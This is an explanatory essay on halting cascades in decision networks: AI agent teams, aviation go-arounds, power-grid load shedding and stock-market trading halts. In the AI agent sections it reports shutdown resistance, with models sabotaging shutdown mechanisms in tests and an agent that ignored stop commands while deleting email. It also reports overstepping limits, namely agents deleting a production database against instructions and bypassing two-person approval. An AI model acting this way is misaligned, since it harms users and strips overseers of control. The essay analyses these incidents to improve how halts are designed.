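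Trained professionals also often fail to stop when they should. Airlines require pilots to break off an unstable approach, for example by climbing away and trying again (a go-around). Perez reports that pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. The figure comes from *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation whose summary gives no source for it. According to an earlier editorial for the Foundation, *The Rare Go-Around* (Donoghue, 2012), studies by Airbus and the US Federal Aviation Administration found that 3 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable and that 2 to 3 per cent of those ended in a go-around.

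Some of those pilots may have decided well, although Perez treats the figure as a failure to decide. A go-around has its own risks, and crews report that one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. Blajev and Curtis say pilots should go around only when continuing is riskier, which is a break-even rule of the same kind. They also found that pilots consider the official criteria unrealistic, and that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Even so, they think far more go-arounds are needed. In a Foundation study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft left the runway, going around could have prevented 83 per cent.

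Just over half of the landing accidents in that study followed a fully stable approach and became unstable only during the landing. A monitor that switched off once the approach was stable would have missed them. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts that continue through the landing, which they suggest could be the most effective single improvement. Stock exchanges go further and halt trading automatically when prices fall past a set limit.

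If a person operates the halt, the model must include the probability that they act. In the earlier example, intervention gained 14 points at a failure rate of 60 per cent. If a person acted on only a random 3 per cent of the alarms, both *r* and *d* would shrink in proportion and the gain would fall to about 0.4 points. The break-even rate would stay the same, so measuring only that rate would not reveal the problem.

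### Halts that come too late or do not hold

Even a person who tries to stop an agent may not succeed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving people and AI agents. In 42 of them, someone recognised the problem but could not regain control by stopping the agent, overriding it or handing the task to a person. In one case, an agent began deleting a user's email and kept going after she repeatedly sent commands from her phone telling it to stop. It had permanently deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

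Only 17 of the 42 involved agents working with high autonomy. The other 25 involved low-autonomy systems, typically chatbots that continued unwanted behaviour after the user objected. In the high-autonomy incidents, people more often had no useful chance to intervene (54 cases). One coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

These counts cannot show how often halts fail, because successful halts are seldom reported as incidents. Wang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from differences between their categories. The cases still show that a simulation should treat failed and late halts separately, since a better stop button would not have saved that database.

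Perez looked for halts in a larger collection, using two language models from different companies to code some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained, nothing stopped the system, though that figure includes incidents in which no stop was possible. Where a stop was possible, agents and physical systems mostly lacked a technical means of being stopped. For harms such as fraud and biased scoring, clear authority to act was mostly missing.

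A warning a few steps ahead may not give a person enough time to act. Perez cites a monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected about 95 per cent of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. Software could act on that warning, but an agent may complete four steps before anyone reads the alert. As in the planner network, the effect of a delay depends on how much work the members do during it.

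Halting an agent late can be worse than not halting it at all. Suppose the delay cuts *r* from 0.3 to 0.05, because most failing agents have already done the damage, while *d* stays at 0.1, because stopping a sound run is still as likely to ruin it. The break-even failure rate then rises from 25 to 67 per cent. At a failure rate of 60 per cent, the effect of halting changes from a gain of 14 percentage points to a loss of one.

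Telling an agent to stop is also less reliable than cutting off its access. In one incident described by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a live database although the user had told it to make no changes. In experiments by Schlatter and others, described by Perez, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs in order to finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and a test with more realistic ones found resistance in about 16 per cent. Another agent complied too readily, shutting itself down and handing over its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a halt should work through controls the agent cannot alter, such as withdrawing its passwords or closing its connections.

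Approval rules can fail in a similar way. An agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the requirement that two people approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A simulation that counted this rule as a working check would have overestimated *h* for that path.

In a network, a halt may also leave some activity running. The developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider may each be able to stop only their own part. When Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Stopping an agent also does not cancel the tasks it has scheduled or recall the instructions it has sent, and either can spread an error. A simulation should therefore leave outgoing messages and scheduled tasks active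 after a halt, unless the operator has a tested way to cancel them.

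## Power grids: cutting load to stop a blackout spreading

In a power grid, automatic shutoffs can spread the failure they are meant to contain. Devices called relays disconnect a transmission line when its current is dangerously high. This protects the line from damage, but its power immediately shifts to other lines and may overload them too.

In November 1965, a relay with a faulty setting disconnected a line between Niagara and Toronto. The power shifted to three parallel lines, which soon overloaded, and their relays disconnected them too. Surplus power from Niagara then flowed south into New York State and overloaded more lines. The blackout affected 30 million customers in seven states and Ontario. Hines and Talukdar (2007), in *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*, argue that it would have been much smaller if the overload on the three parallel lines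 had ended quickly.

### Locally correct decisions

A grid is a decision network because each relay's decision changes the currents that other relays measure. The eastern US grid has about 50,000 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Hundreds of people and thousands of automatic devices control it, and most of the devices follow simple rules based only on local measurements.

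After the first fault in 1965, the relays that disconnected overloaded lines worked as designed. Each decision was correct for its own line but harmful to the grid as a whole, so a check on each relay would have found nothing wrong. In contrast, the false claims planted in teams of language-model agents were wrong from the start, so a good enough check could reject them.

Failures in a grid also do not simply pass from neighbour to neighbour. In a common approximation, the power *P*ᵢ that enters the grid at bus *i* must equal the power that leaves along its lines:

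*P*ᵢ = Σⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)/*X*ᵢⱼ.

Here θ is the voltage angle at each bus, and *X* is the reactance of a line, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. The equations for all the buses must hold at once, so losing one line can raise or lower the flow on lines far away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives a small example in which bus 2 fails. In an electrical network, the power then goes through buses 5 and 6, and bus 3 ends up carrying none, whereas a model of contagion between neighbours would move bus 2's load to buses 1 and 3.

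### Cutting load in time

Cutting some customers' supply can stop a cascade by relieving overloaded lines before their relays disconnect them. Suppose four identical lines carry 900 megawatts to a city, 225 each, and each can safely carry 300. If one line fails, the other three carry 300 each, so the grid meets the engineers' rule that it must survive any single loss. If two fail, the remaining two have to carry 450 each, and the city will lose all 900 megawatts when their relays disconnect them. Cutting the city's demand and generation by 300 megawatts each before that happens keeps the other 600 flowing. If the cut comes only after a third line has failed, it has to be 600 megawatts.

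There is often some time to act, because a line can carry too much current for seconds or minutes before it sags into a tree or its relay disconnects it. In a 1996 blackout in the western United States, overloads lasted 22 seconds before a rapid series of relay actions began.

On 2 July that summer, a cascade in the west cut off 2 million customers. The same disturbance recurred the next day, but operators cut the supply to most of Boise, Idaho, and the blackout was far smaller. Such comparisons from a working grid are rare, but this one cannot measure the effect of cutting load precisely, because conditions may have differed between the two days and the operators were probably more alert on the second.

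In Italy's blackout of September 2003, operators reduced power transfers too late to prevent a cascade. After a line in Switzerland touched a tree, Italian and Swiss operators agreed to reduce transfers by 6,500 megawatts. They began about 20 minutes after the first failure, but the cascade started before the reduction had taken full effect, and almost all of Italy's 57 million people lost power. *A Decentralized Approach to Reducing the Social Costs of Cascading Failures* (Hines, 2007) describes the operators' choice of action as nearly optimal but their timing as perilously poor.

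### Software agents that cut load

Hines and Talukdar wanted to make such cuts automatic without relying on a central control room. They simulated a network with a software agent at every bus, each able to cut only the load or generation at its own location. An agent that detects an overload looks for the cheapest set of cuts, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, across the buses it has data for. In simplified form, it minimises

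*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + …

while requiring, for every line it monitors, that

*I* − (*D*₁*x*₁ + *D*₂*x*₂ + …) ≤ *m* × the line's limit.

Here *c* is the cost of cutting one megawatt at a bus, *I* is the line's present current, and *D* is how much cutting one megawatt at that bus reduces the current. The multiple *m* falls from 1.3 to 1 over four time steps, so the agents remove the overload gradually. The total load cut must equal the total generation cut.

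Each agent plans cuts for its whole neighbourhood but carries out only its own part of the first step. It then takes new measurements and plans again. This method, called model predictive control, lets agents correct mistakes in their earlier predictions.

The simulation used a standard test network with 118 buses and started with two lines failing at once, chosen from 100 pairs whose loss caused an overload. Cutting load cost a randomly assigned $500 to $1,500 per megawatt, and cutting generation cost $30. Agents received continuous measurements from buses within a set distance, which varied from one to six lines, and had rough estimates for buses up to ten lines away.

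Hines and Talukdar ran each of 771 simulations twice, once with cooperating agents and once with agents acting independently. Each cooperating agent compared its plan with those of other agents that seemed to need to act. If the plans differed greatly, the agents exchanged data and recalculated, up to three times. This helps when one agent detects an overload that only a more distant agent can relieve. In one run where agents received measurements from two lines away, the cooperating agents removed the overload in the planned four steps, but the independent agents did not remove it in the time allowed. Cooperating agents also did much better overall.

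These runs measured how quickly and closely the agents followed the planned reduction in overload. They did not simulate relays disconnecting lines while the agents worked, so they could not show how much the agents would reduce the size of a blackout.

Hines and Talukdar (2009), in *Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures in power grids*, added such relays in a second simulation. A relay disconnected a line once the line's accumulated excess current passed a threshold. They tested ten sets of 4 to 15 simultaneous line failures on each of ten heavily loaded versions of a 300-bus network. Every version could survive the loss of any single line. They compared blackouts without control, with agents, and with one central controller that had perfect information.

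Without control, the average blackout cut off 7,593 megawatts, or 32.6 per cent of demand. Agents reduced the average size, and came closer to the central controller's results as they shared data and goals with more neighbours. In Hines's thesis, which used 100 random disturbances to the same network, the agents cut the average cost by nearly a factor of ten.

The cuts can be far smaller than the blackout they prevent. In one case, the loss of seven lines would have caused an almost total blackout. The central controller prevented it by cutting 100 megawatts, or 0.43 per cent of demand. It chose the customers who were least costly to cut, so they accounted for 0.035 per cent of the total value of demand.

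Without control, the published costs of the 100 cases averaged $5.6 million, with a lowest cost of $39 and a highest of $147 million. The costliest case alone accounts for more than a quarter of the average, so an agent system that prevented a few extreme blackouts could greatly reduce the average without helping in most cases.

The average cost also looks too low for the average load lost, at about $740 per megawatt. The costliest blackout cost at least about $6,300 per megawatt, even if it cut off the entire grid. Uncontrolled blackouts don't selectively cut off the customers whose outages cost least, so one of the figures may be wrong.

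In their 2007 paper, Hines and Talukdar also estimate whether the system would be worth installing. They put the expected cost of large cascades in the eastern US grid at $800 million a year, and the cost of equipping all 50,000 buses at $68 million a year. The agents would therefore have to reduce the expected cost of cascades by 8.5 per cent to pay for themselves. As an illustration, they assume that the agents halve the frequency of large cascades, which would save $400 million a year.

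They also identify two ways the agents could do harm. In a very fast cascade, cuts based on outdated measurements might spread the failure. If operators can set the cost of cutting their own customers' supply, each has an incentive to set it high so that agents cut a neighbour's customers instead. Neither simulation tested this conflict of interest.

### Removing lightly loaded parts

In load shedding, cuts are chosen for their effect on particular overloaded lines. Motter, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), tested a simpler targeted intervention, removing the least loaded parts of a network immediately after the first failure, before the cascade spreads.

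In Motter's model, every node sends one packet to every other node along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of packets that pass through it, including those it sends and receives, and its capacity is its original load multiplied by a safety factor. When nodes fail, packets take new routes, and any node pushed above its capacity fails too. Motter and Yang say this simple model captures how failures can jump to distant parts of a network and why some do far more damage than others.

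A network with one hub and four outer nodes shows why removing lightly loaded nodes can help. Each node sends one packet to every other node, so there are 20 packets, and all of them pass through the hub. An outer node handles only the 8 packets it sends or receives. Removing one outer node leaves 12 packets, which cuts the hub's load by 40 per cent.

Motter simulated networks of 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes had many more connections than the rest. With a safety factor of 1.5, removing the five most heavily loaded nodes started a cascade that left about 6 per cent of the nodes in the largest connected group. Deliberately removing lightly loaded nodes straight after the first failures raised that share to about 60 per cent.

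Motter calls deliberately removing nodes costless because nobody has to build anything, but on a grid the removed nodes could be whole towns. His measure counts the nodes that stay connected and gives no extra weight to those with more customers. Once the intervention removes more than 40 per cent of the nodes, it causes almost all the damage itself. A real operator would have to compare node removal with load shedding by the value of the supply lost under each.

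The benefit of removing nodes also depends on how unevenly load is spread across the network. *Cascading failures in spatially-embedded random networks* (2013) predicts that removal will be much less successful in networks where nodes connect only to others nearby. Load is more even in these networks, so fewer nodes add a lot of load to others while carrying little themselves.

### Choosing the wrong components

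Models that send packets along shortest paths represent electricity poorly, because electricity divides among all the available routes. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) explains that researchers still use models that consider only a grid's topology because they need far less data than models of power flow. The most detailed physical models are often too slow for testing many failures on a large grid.

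Hines and colleagues tested whether the simpler approach gives the right answers. They used the 300-bus test network and 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with 336 to 1,473 buses. They removed up to ten buses from each network, either at random or in order of some measure of importance. They then calculated the damage in three ways: the increase in the average path length between buses, the loss of connections to generators, and the size of the blackout in a simulation of power flow and relays.

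Which buses mattered most depended on which of the three measures was used. They were the buses on many shortest paths when judged by average path length, and the buses with the most neighbours when judged by connections to generators. In the power-flow simulation, removing the buses that carried the most power caused the worst blackouts.

Removing ten of those high-power buses blacked out an average of 72 per cent of the load in the 40 areas, compared with 20 per cent for random buses and 5 per cent for the buses carrying the least power. An earlier topological study by Wang and Rong had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded buses could cause disproportionately large failures, so an operator who relied on it might have protected the wrong substations.

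Across individual simulations, the correlation between lost connections to generators and blackout size was only 0.477. Some removals that broke fewer than 10 per cent of these connections still caused very large blackouts. Averages hid this weak correlation because targeted attacks did more harm than random failures by both measures.

The 5 per cent figure measures the harm from removing lightly loaded buses in a grid that was otherwise working. Motter proposed removing them after a serious failure, so the figure does not refute his idea. Testing it would require starting a cascade in a power-flow simulation and comparing the total load lost with and without early removal of those buses. Hines and colleagues did not compare their simulation with real blackouts, so its rankings still need checking.

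### When fewer small blackouts lead to more large ones

The simulations described so far each model a single cascade on a fixed grid. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and Ian Dobson also modelled how the grid changes between blackouts. Their model, OPA, simulates cascades of overloaded lines over years in which demand grows and engineers upgrade the grid. Growing demand moves the grid towards the threshold for large cascades, and upgrades after blackouts move it back. The simulated grid tends to settle near the threshold, where blackouts range from the loss of a single customer to a complete collapse.

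*Time to Rightsize the Grid?* (Fairley, 2014) describes how economic pressure to get the most from an investment leads companies to load their lines more heavily, which raises the risk of costly blackouts. *The Dynamics of Blackouts in Power Transmission Systems and other Infrastructure Systems*, a list of a research group's publications, includes four papers on how attempts to reduce blackouts affect this process. The group found that suppressing small blackouts can make large ones more frequent.

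Suppose small blackouts begin when demand reaches 90 per cent of a grid's capacity, and large ones become possible at 95 per cent. After each small blackout, engineers add enough capacity to bring demand back to 80 per cent, so the grid never reaches 95. Now suppose a new control system prevents the small blackouts but cannot stop large ones. Without small blackouts to prompt them, the engineers don't add capacity, and demand grows until it passes 95 per cent.

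Such an intervention can raise the total damage even if it reduces the number of blackouts. Suppose a grid averages ten small blackouts and one large one per decade, and that a small one does 1 unit of damage and a large one does 100. The total is 110 units per decade. If the intervention halves the number of small blackouts but raises the average number of large ones to 1.2, the grid has fewer blackouts, but the damage rises to 125 units.

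The same process could reduce the benefit of the software agents. Hines and Talukdar list more efficient use of existing lines as a second advantage, because a grid that responds better to failures can operate with smaller safety margins. Their simulations keep demand and line capacity the same with and without the agents. If operators loaded the lines more heavily because of the agents, some of the reliability gain would disappear.

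As a precaution, grid operators could treat each emergency cut as a near miss and upgrade the overloaded lines even if no blackout followed. A modeller could test this by simulating several decades of grid operation in two versions, one where blackouts trigger upgrades and one where emergency cuts do.

OPA's result depends on how it assumes owners respond to blackouts, and a company that planned upgrades from demand forecasts might avoid the problem. The result also depends on the network, and Fairley reports an objection that the team's artificial networks lacked the mix of voltages and branching patterns found in real grids. The simulations therefore show that the side effect is possible, but not how strong it would be in a particular country.

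### Estimating *R* from outage records

Dobson used utilities' records of when lines failed to estimate how far failures spread. He counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked the start of a new generation of outages.

Suppose a utility records outages at 14:00:05, 14:00:20, 14:07:10, 14:07:30, 14:31:00 and 17:00:00. The first five form a cascade with generations of two, two and one, and the sixth starts another cascade. Three of the six outages came after an earlier generation in the same cascade, so the estimate of *R* is 3/6, or 0.5. The one-minute limit is only a convention. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) continues this work with utility data on the short timescale at which relays act.

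An average *R* can understate the risk of large blackouts. A branching process with Poisson offspring predicts that one cascade in 2,800 will reach ten outages when *R* is 0.28, the estimate from transmission records mentioned earlier, and almost one in five when *R* is 0.9. If a grid is usually far below the threshold but approaches it on a few very busy days, the average will mostly reflect the quiet days. An operator should therefore estimate *R* separately for different levels of demand and kinds of weather, although this leaves fewer records for the conditions that matter most.

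### Comparing simulated blackouts with history

According to Hines and Talukdar, an exponential curve fits the sizes of blackouts in the United States up to 800 megawatts, but larger blackouts follow a power law and are much more common than that curve predicts. A realistic simulation should reproduce this pattern.

Matching the historical distribution of blackout sizes is a weak test of a model, because very different models can pass it. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) describes a model in which overloaded lines fail with some probability. The model produces the same kind of power-law tail as earlier models that removed every overloaded line. A branching process at its critical threshold also produces a power law, though it doesn't represent electricity. Even if all these models matched the historical distribution, they could predict different effects for the same intervention.

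A model of cascades can be tested more closely against records of which lines failed, and in what order. But *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) notes that such records are generally not public, although American utilities report them to an industry database. The paper proposes inferring sets of line failures that could explain the amount of power lost in each region. These sets can give planners realistic starting points for a simulation, but they cannot independently confirm a model of cascades, since several sets may fit the same regional losses.

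Recent simulations also examine possible future grids. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) starts with grids that can survive any single line failure, then tests pairs of failures and removes lines as they overload. If the grid splits, the model calculates how fast the frequency changes in each part, which depends on the power imbalance and how many heavy rotating generators are running. Past blackouts could help test these calculations, but they cannot show whether the assumed future grid is realistic.

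The two days in July 1996 would be especially useful for testing an intervention. A modeller could set up the simulation from records of the first day, check that it reproduced the cascade, and then add the load cut in Boise to see whether the simulated blackout shrank about as much as the real one did. Motter and Yang warn that small errors in the starting conditions can greatly change a simulated cascade, so even a good model might not reproduce every step. The modeller should therefore run many simulations with slightly different starting conditions and compare the range of outcomes with what happened.

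### What decades of records make possible

A long record of blackouts can show how often cascades start, which experiments with planted errors cannot. Hines's thesis covers US blackouts from 1984 to 2006. Excluding those caused by hurricanes, earthquakes, ice storms, tornadoes and supply shortages, there were about 12 large transmission blackouts a year, each affecting at least 300 megawatts or 50,000 customers. An operator can estimate how much damage an intervention would prevent each year by combining such a rate with the intervention's simulated effect.

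A long record also includes people's responses to earlier failures. After New York's 1977 blackout, most North American operators adopted the single-loss rule. Hines found that large blackouts were not becoming less frequent or less damaging, despite many technical and organisational changes. The grid might have become less reliable without those changes, but the finding shows that improving individual controls need not reduce the total damage. A test lasting a few minutes could not reveal this.

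Researchers can repeat the same agent-team task with and without an intervention, whereas a grid's history usually contains only one version of each event. Agent teams lack a comparable record of naturally occurring errors, but an operator could gradually build one by logging those errors, every intervention and any later change in workload or checking. The log would also have to note each change of model, because a new model may make different mistakes and earlier estimates of *R* may no longer apply.

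## Financial markets: trading halts

An exchange can stop trading and restart it within seconds, whereas halting a power grid would cause a blackout. Exchanges have used trading halts for decades, so markets are among the few decision networks with records of what happens after a halt. Each trader's orders change the price, and other traders, many of them programs, react to the new price. A halt interrupts these reactions. But traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, helping to cause the fall it is meant to stop.

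### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how this "flash crash" unfolded. The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and the value of waiting E-mini buy orders had dropped by 55 per cent since the morning.

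At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts earlier, when it traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

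High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first of these contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon began to sell too. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price fell by another 1.7 per cent.

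Like the relays in a power grid, the fund's program followed a rule that usually works. Selling in proportion to volume avoids swamping a market as long as high volume reflects many willing buyers. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

Stop orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, added to the decline. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, describes the last second before the pause. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,058.25. That triggered a second stop order, for 150 contracts at 1,059, which took the price to 1,056.

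The exchange guarded against such chains with software that paused trading for five seconds if stop orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points. During a pause, traders could still place most kinds of order and change or cancel existing ones, but the exchange carried out no trades. The software paused trading at 2:45:28. Trading resumed at about 1,056.75, and the price rose by almost 4 per cent within three minutes.

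### What one pause can show

The timing suggests that the pause helped. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, reports a CFTC staff finding that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, so on average it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The sale alone therefore cannot explain the crash. Other traders' reactions must have contributed, and a pause can interrupt them.

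But nobody can rerun the day without the pause. Buyers might have returned anyway, because the price had already fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Duffy, who had an interest in crediting his company's safeguard, describes several firms resuming buying at the low of 1,056, apparently just before the pause began. Even if the pause did stop the crash, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5 per cent.

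According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought that the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but could be too short after important news. Five seconds gives programs plenty of time to react, but is hardly enough for a person to find out whether an alarming report is true.

### Halting only part of a market

The pause applied only to the E-mini. As its price recovered, many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling. Firms that normally offered to buy them had programs that paused automatically after sharp price moves so that staff could check for faulty data and excessive risk. Some firms then withdrew from the market, while others went back to trading by hand but could not keep up with almost ten times the usual volume.

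Sell orders kept arriving with almost nobody to buy. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that firms had never expected anyone to accept. Only a small part of the market was affected this badly, and over 98 per cent of all shares traded within 10 per cent of their earlier price. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm.

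Each firm that paused its own trading protected itself but left the market with one fewer buyer. The E-mini pause stopped trading for buyers and sellers alike, which gave new buy orders time to build up. In any decision network, halting a member can make a cascade worse if that member has been limiting it. For example, halting the only reliable checker in a team of agents would let more errors spread.

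A local halt can also push trading elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some shares, and orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Duffy blames this for deepening some of the falls. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the SEC's chair also said differences between exchanges' rules had made the disruption worse. A market-wide halt, called a circuit breaker, existed but was not triggered, because the Dow Jones index of large companies had fallen by just under 10 per cent and the threshold at that time of day was 20 per cent.

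### Simulating a crash

Agent-based market models simulate individual traders and the order book, the exchange's list of orders waiting for a match. Suppose the book contains orders to buy 100 contracts at $99, 100 at $98 and 100 at $90. A trader who immediately sells 250 contracts fills the orders at $99 and $98 and pushes the price down to $90. If the book had contained orders for 300 contracts at $99, the same sale would not have moved the price below $99. A crash therefore depends on how many buy orders are waiting near the current price, as well as on how much traders sell.

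The traders in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) have no strategy. Each class of trader places orders at its own speed and in its own part of the order book, and the classes take part in the same proportions as in the real market. *Post Flash Crash Recovery* (Veryzhenko and Oriol, 2016) lists the classes: fundamental traders, who trade on an estimate of an asset's value; market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell; high-frequency traders; small traders; and opportunistic traders. In this model, the high-frequency traders caused contracts to pass rapidly back and forth.

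*High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022) describes a later simulator, calibrated to market data, that produces realistic E-mini prices down to the millisecond. Besides fundamental traders and market makers, it includes momentum traders, who follow the recent direction of the price, and noise traders, whose orders contain no information. Gao and colleagues simulated the 2010 crash, then reran it many times under different conditions to find out what made it more or less severe.

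For testing halts, the most useful of these models comes from Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016), in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*. Its slow traders choose between two rules and tend to switch to whichever has been more profitable:

trend follower's order = *α*(*P*(*t* − 1) − *P*(*t* − 2)) + noise

fundamental trader's order = *α*′(*F*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1)) + noise

Here *P* is the price, *F* is the asset's underlying value, *t* is the time in minutes, and *α* and *α*′ set how strongly traders respond. A positive result means an order to buy. If the price has just fallen from 100 to 98 and the underlying value is still 100, trend followers tend to sell and fundamental traders tend to buy.

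Fast traders enter the market only when the last price change exceeds their own threshold. Each then buys or sells with equal probability, places an order near the best available price, and cancels it if the trade would lose money. Their holdings cannot exceed 3,000, a limit based on the behaviour of real high-frequency traders.

Crashes in this model need no outside trigger such as a huge sale. A large price change brings in many fast traders at once. If sellers happen to outnumber buyers, they use up the waiting buy orders and widen the gap between buying and selling prices. During crashes, 83 per cent of fast traders' sell orders immediately matched a waiting buy order, compared with 11 per cent in normal times.

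Jacob Leal and Napoletano define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. They ran their model 50 times for 1,200 simulated minutes and report an average of 4.636 crashes per run. This average probably leaves out runs without a crash, because 50 whole numbers cannot average 4.636. Even so, 1,200 minutes is about three US trading days, so the simulated market crashes far more often than a real one. Researchers can therefore use the model to compare rules, but not to estimate how many crashes a rule would prevent each year.

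The evidence on what causes crashes also conflicts. No crashes occurred in the model when fast traders were absent, and Jacob Leal and Napoletano conclude that these traders both cause crashes and help the market recover. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of E-mini trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 crash and traded that day as they had on the previous three days. The two findings are compatible if ordinary high-frequency trading becomes harmful only when other buyers are scarce. But a modeller who blamed only the fast traders might choose the wrong intervention.

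### Switching a halt on and off

Jacob Leal and Napoletano tested two kinds of five-minute trading halt. One starts after the price has moved by more than 5 per cent, and the other, a price limit, stops trading before such a move can happen. They also tested three rules for fast traders: a minimum time before they could cancel an order, a fee for cancelling, and a tax on completed trades. In the next table, volatility measures how much the price varied from minute to minute.

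| Rule | Crashes per run | Average duration, minutes | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.6 | 7.1 | 0.016 |
| Halt after a 5% move | not reported | 13.3 | 0.010 |
| Price limit at 5% | none | – | 0.005 |
| Orders must stay 5 minutes | 1.1 | 13.9 | 0.005 |
| Orders must stay 20 minutes | 1.0 | 26.3 | 0.007 |
| Orders must stay 40 minutes | none | – | 0.002 |
| 1% cancellation fee | 2.1 | 12.1 | 0.007 |
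| 1% transaction tax | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0.009 |

The halt after a 5 per cent move could not reduce the number of crashes, because the fall that triggers it already counts as one. It made the average crash 6.2 minutes longer, but the market was closed for five of those minutes. If each crash triggered one halt, the remaining 1.2 minutes could easily be due to chance. Jacob Leal and Napoletano call the halt's effect on volatility negligible, although their figures show a drop of more than a third.

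The price limit's perfect record is also partly due to how the study defines a crash, since a rule that forbids 5 per cent moves will prevent most events defined by a 5 per cent fall. A fairer comparison would measure how far the price fell below the underlying value and how many people were unable to sell. The study does not report the depth of crashes under any rule.

Rules that slow down fast traders made crashes rarer but longer. Fast traders help the market recover because a large price move brings in many of them, about half as buyers, and their outdated orders disappear quickly. Total time in crashes can still fall under such rules. In runs with at least one crash, it was about 33 minutes without any rule and 16 minutes when orders had to stay for five minutes.

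The traders in this model also do not use a halt to check their data, look for news or decide that the price has become a bargain. These are the main purpose of a halt, so the simulation probably underestimates how much one can help. The traders also do not sell early when a halt is near, so the simulation leaves out what may be the main harm of halts.

### Selling before the halt

Suppose an investor has borrowed money to buy shares and knows that the exchange will close for the day if prices fall by 7 per cent. Once it closes, the investor cannot sell, even if the news gets worse, and might be unable to repay the loan. Selling beforehand is safer, but it pushes the price closer to the limit. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that a halt can make prices more variable by leading people to trade earlier than they otherwise would.

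*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models a market with two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a share's future payout will grow. Without a rule that halts trading, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth. When trading halts, the optimists can no longer risk holding shares with borrowed money, so the price falls to the pessimists' valuation, however little wealth they have.

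For example, suppose the optimists value the share at $100 and the pessimists at $90. If the pessimists have a tenth of the wealth, the price without a closure rule is about $99, so closure lowers it by about $9. If they have half the wealth, the price is about $95 and closure lowers it by only $5. The effect is strongest when pessimists have little wealth.

The optimists know how a trading halt would affect the price, so they reduce their holdings as a halt gets closer. Their selling lowers the price and makes it more volatile, so it is more likely to reach the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

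Even with this effect, the rule does some of what regulators want. In the model, it reduces the typical gap between a day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps rarer, but it also makes medium-sized gaps more common and raises volatility. Whether the rule appears to help therefore depends on which of these a regulator measures.

The model's market works well without intervention by design. It has no faulty programs and no missing information, so a halt has little to fix. The model shows that anticipating a halt does harm, but not that this harm usually exceeds the halt's benefit. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report that market data support the model's predictions and find that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall.

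A simulation can make a harmful halt look useful if it leaves out traders who sell early because they expect the halt. Suppose that without a halt, prices reach a threshold on 10 days in 1,000, and on 4 of those days the fall becomes a crash. A halt at the threshold cuts the share of such days that end in a crash from 40 to 20 per cent. A simulation that assumes traders behave as before predicts two crashes in 1,000 days. But if early selling raises the number of days at the threshold to 25, there will be five crashes, one more than without the halt. The halt reduces the number of crashes only if prices reach the threshold on fewer than 20 days.

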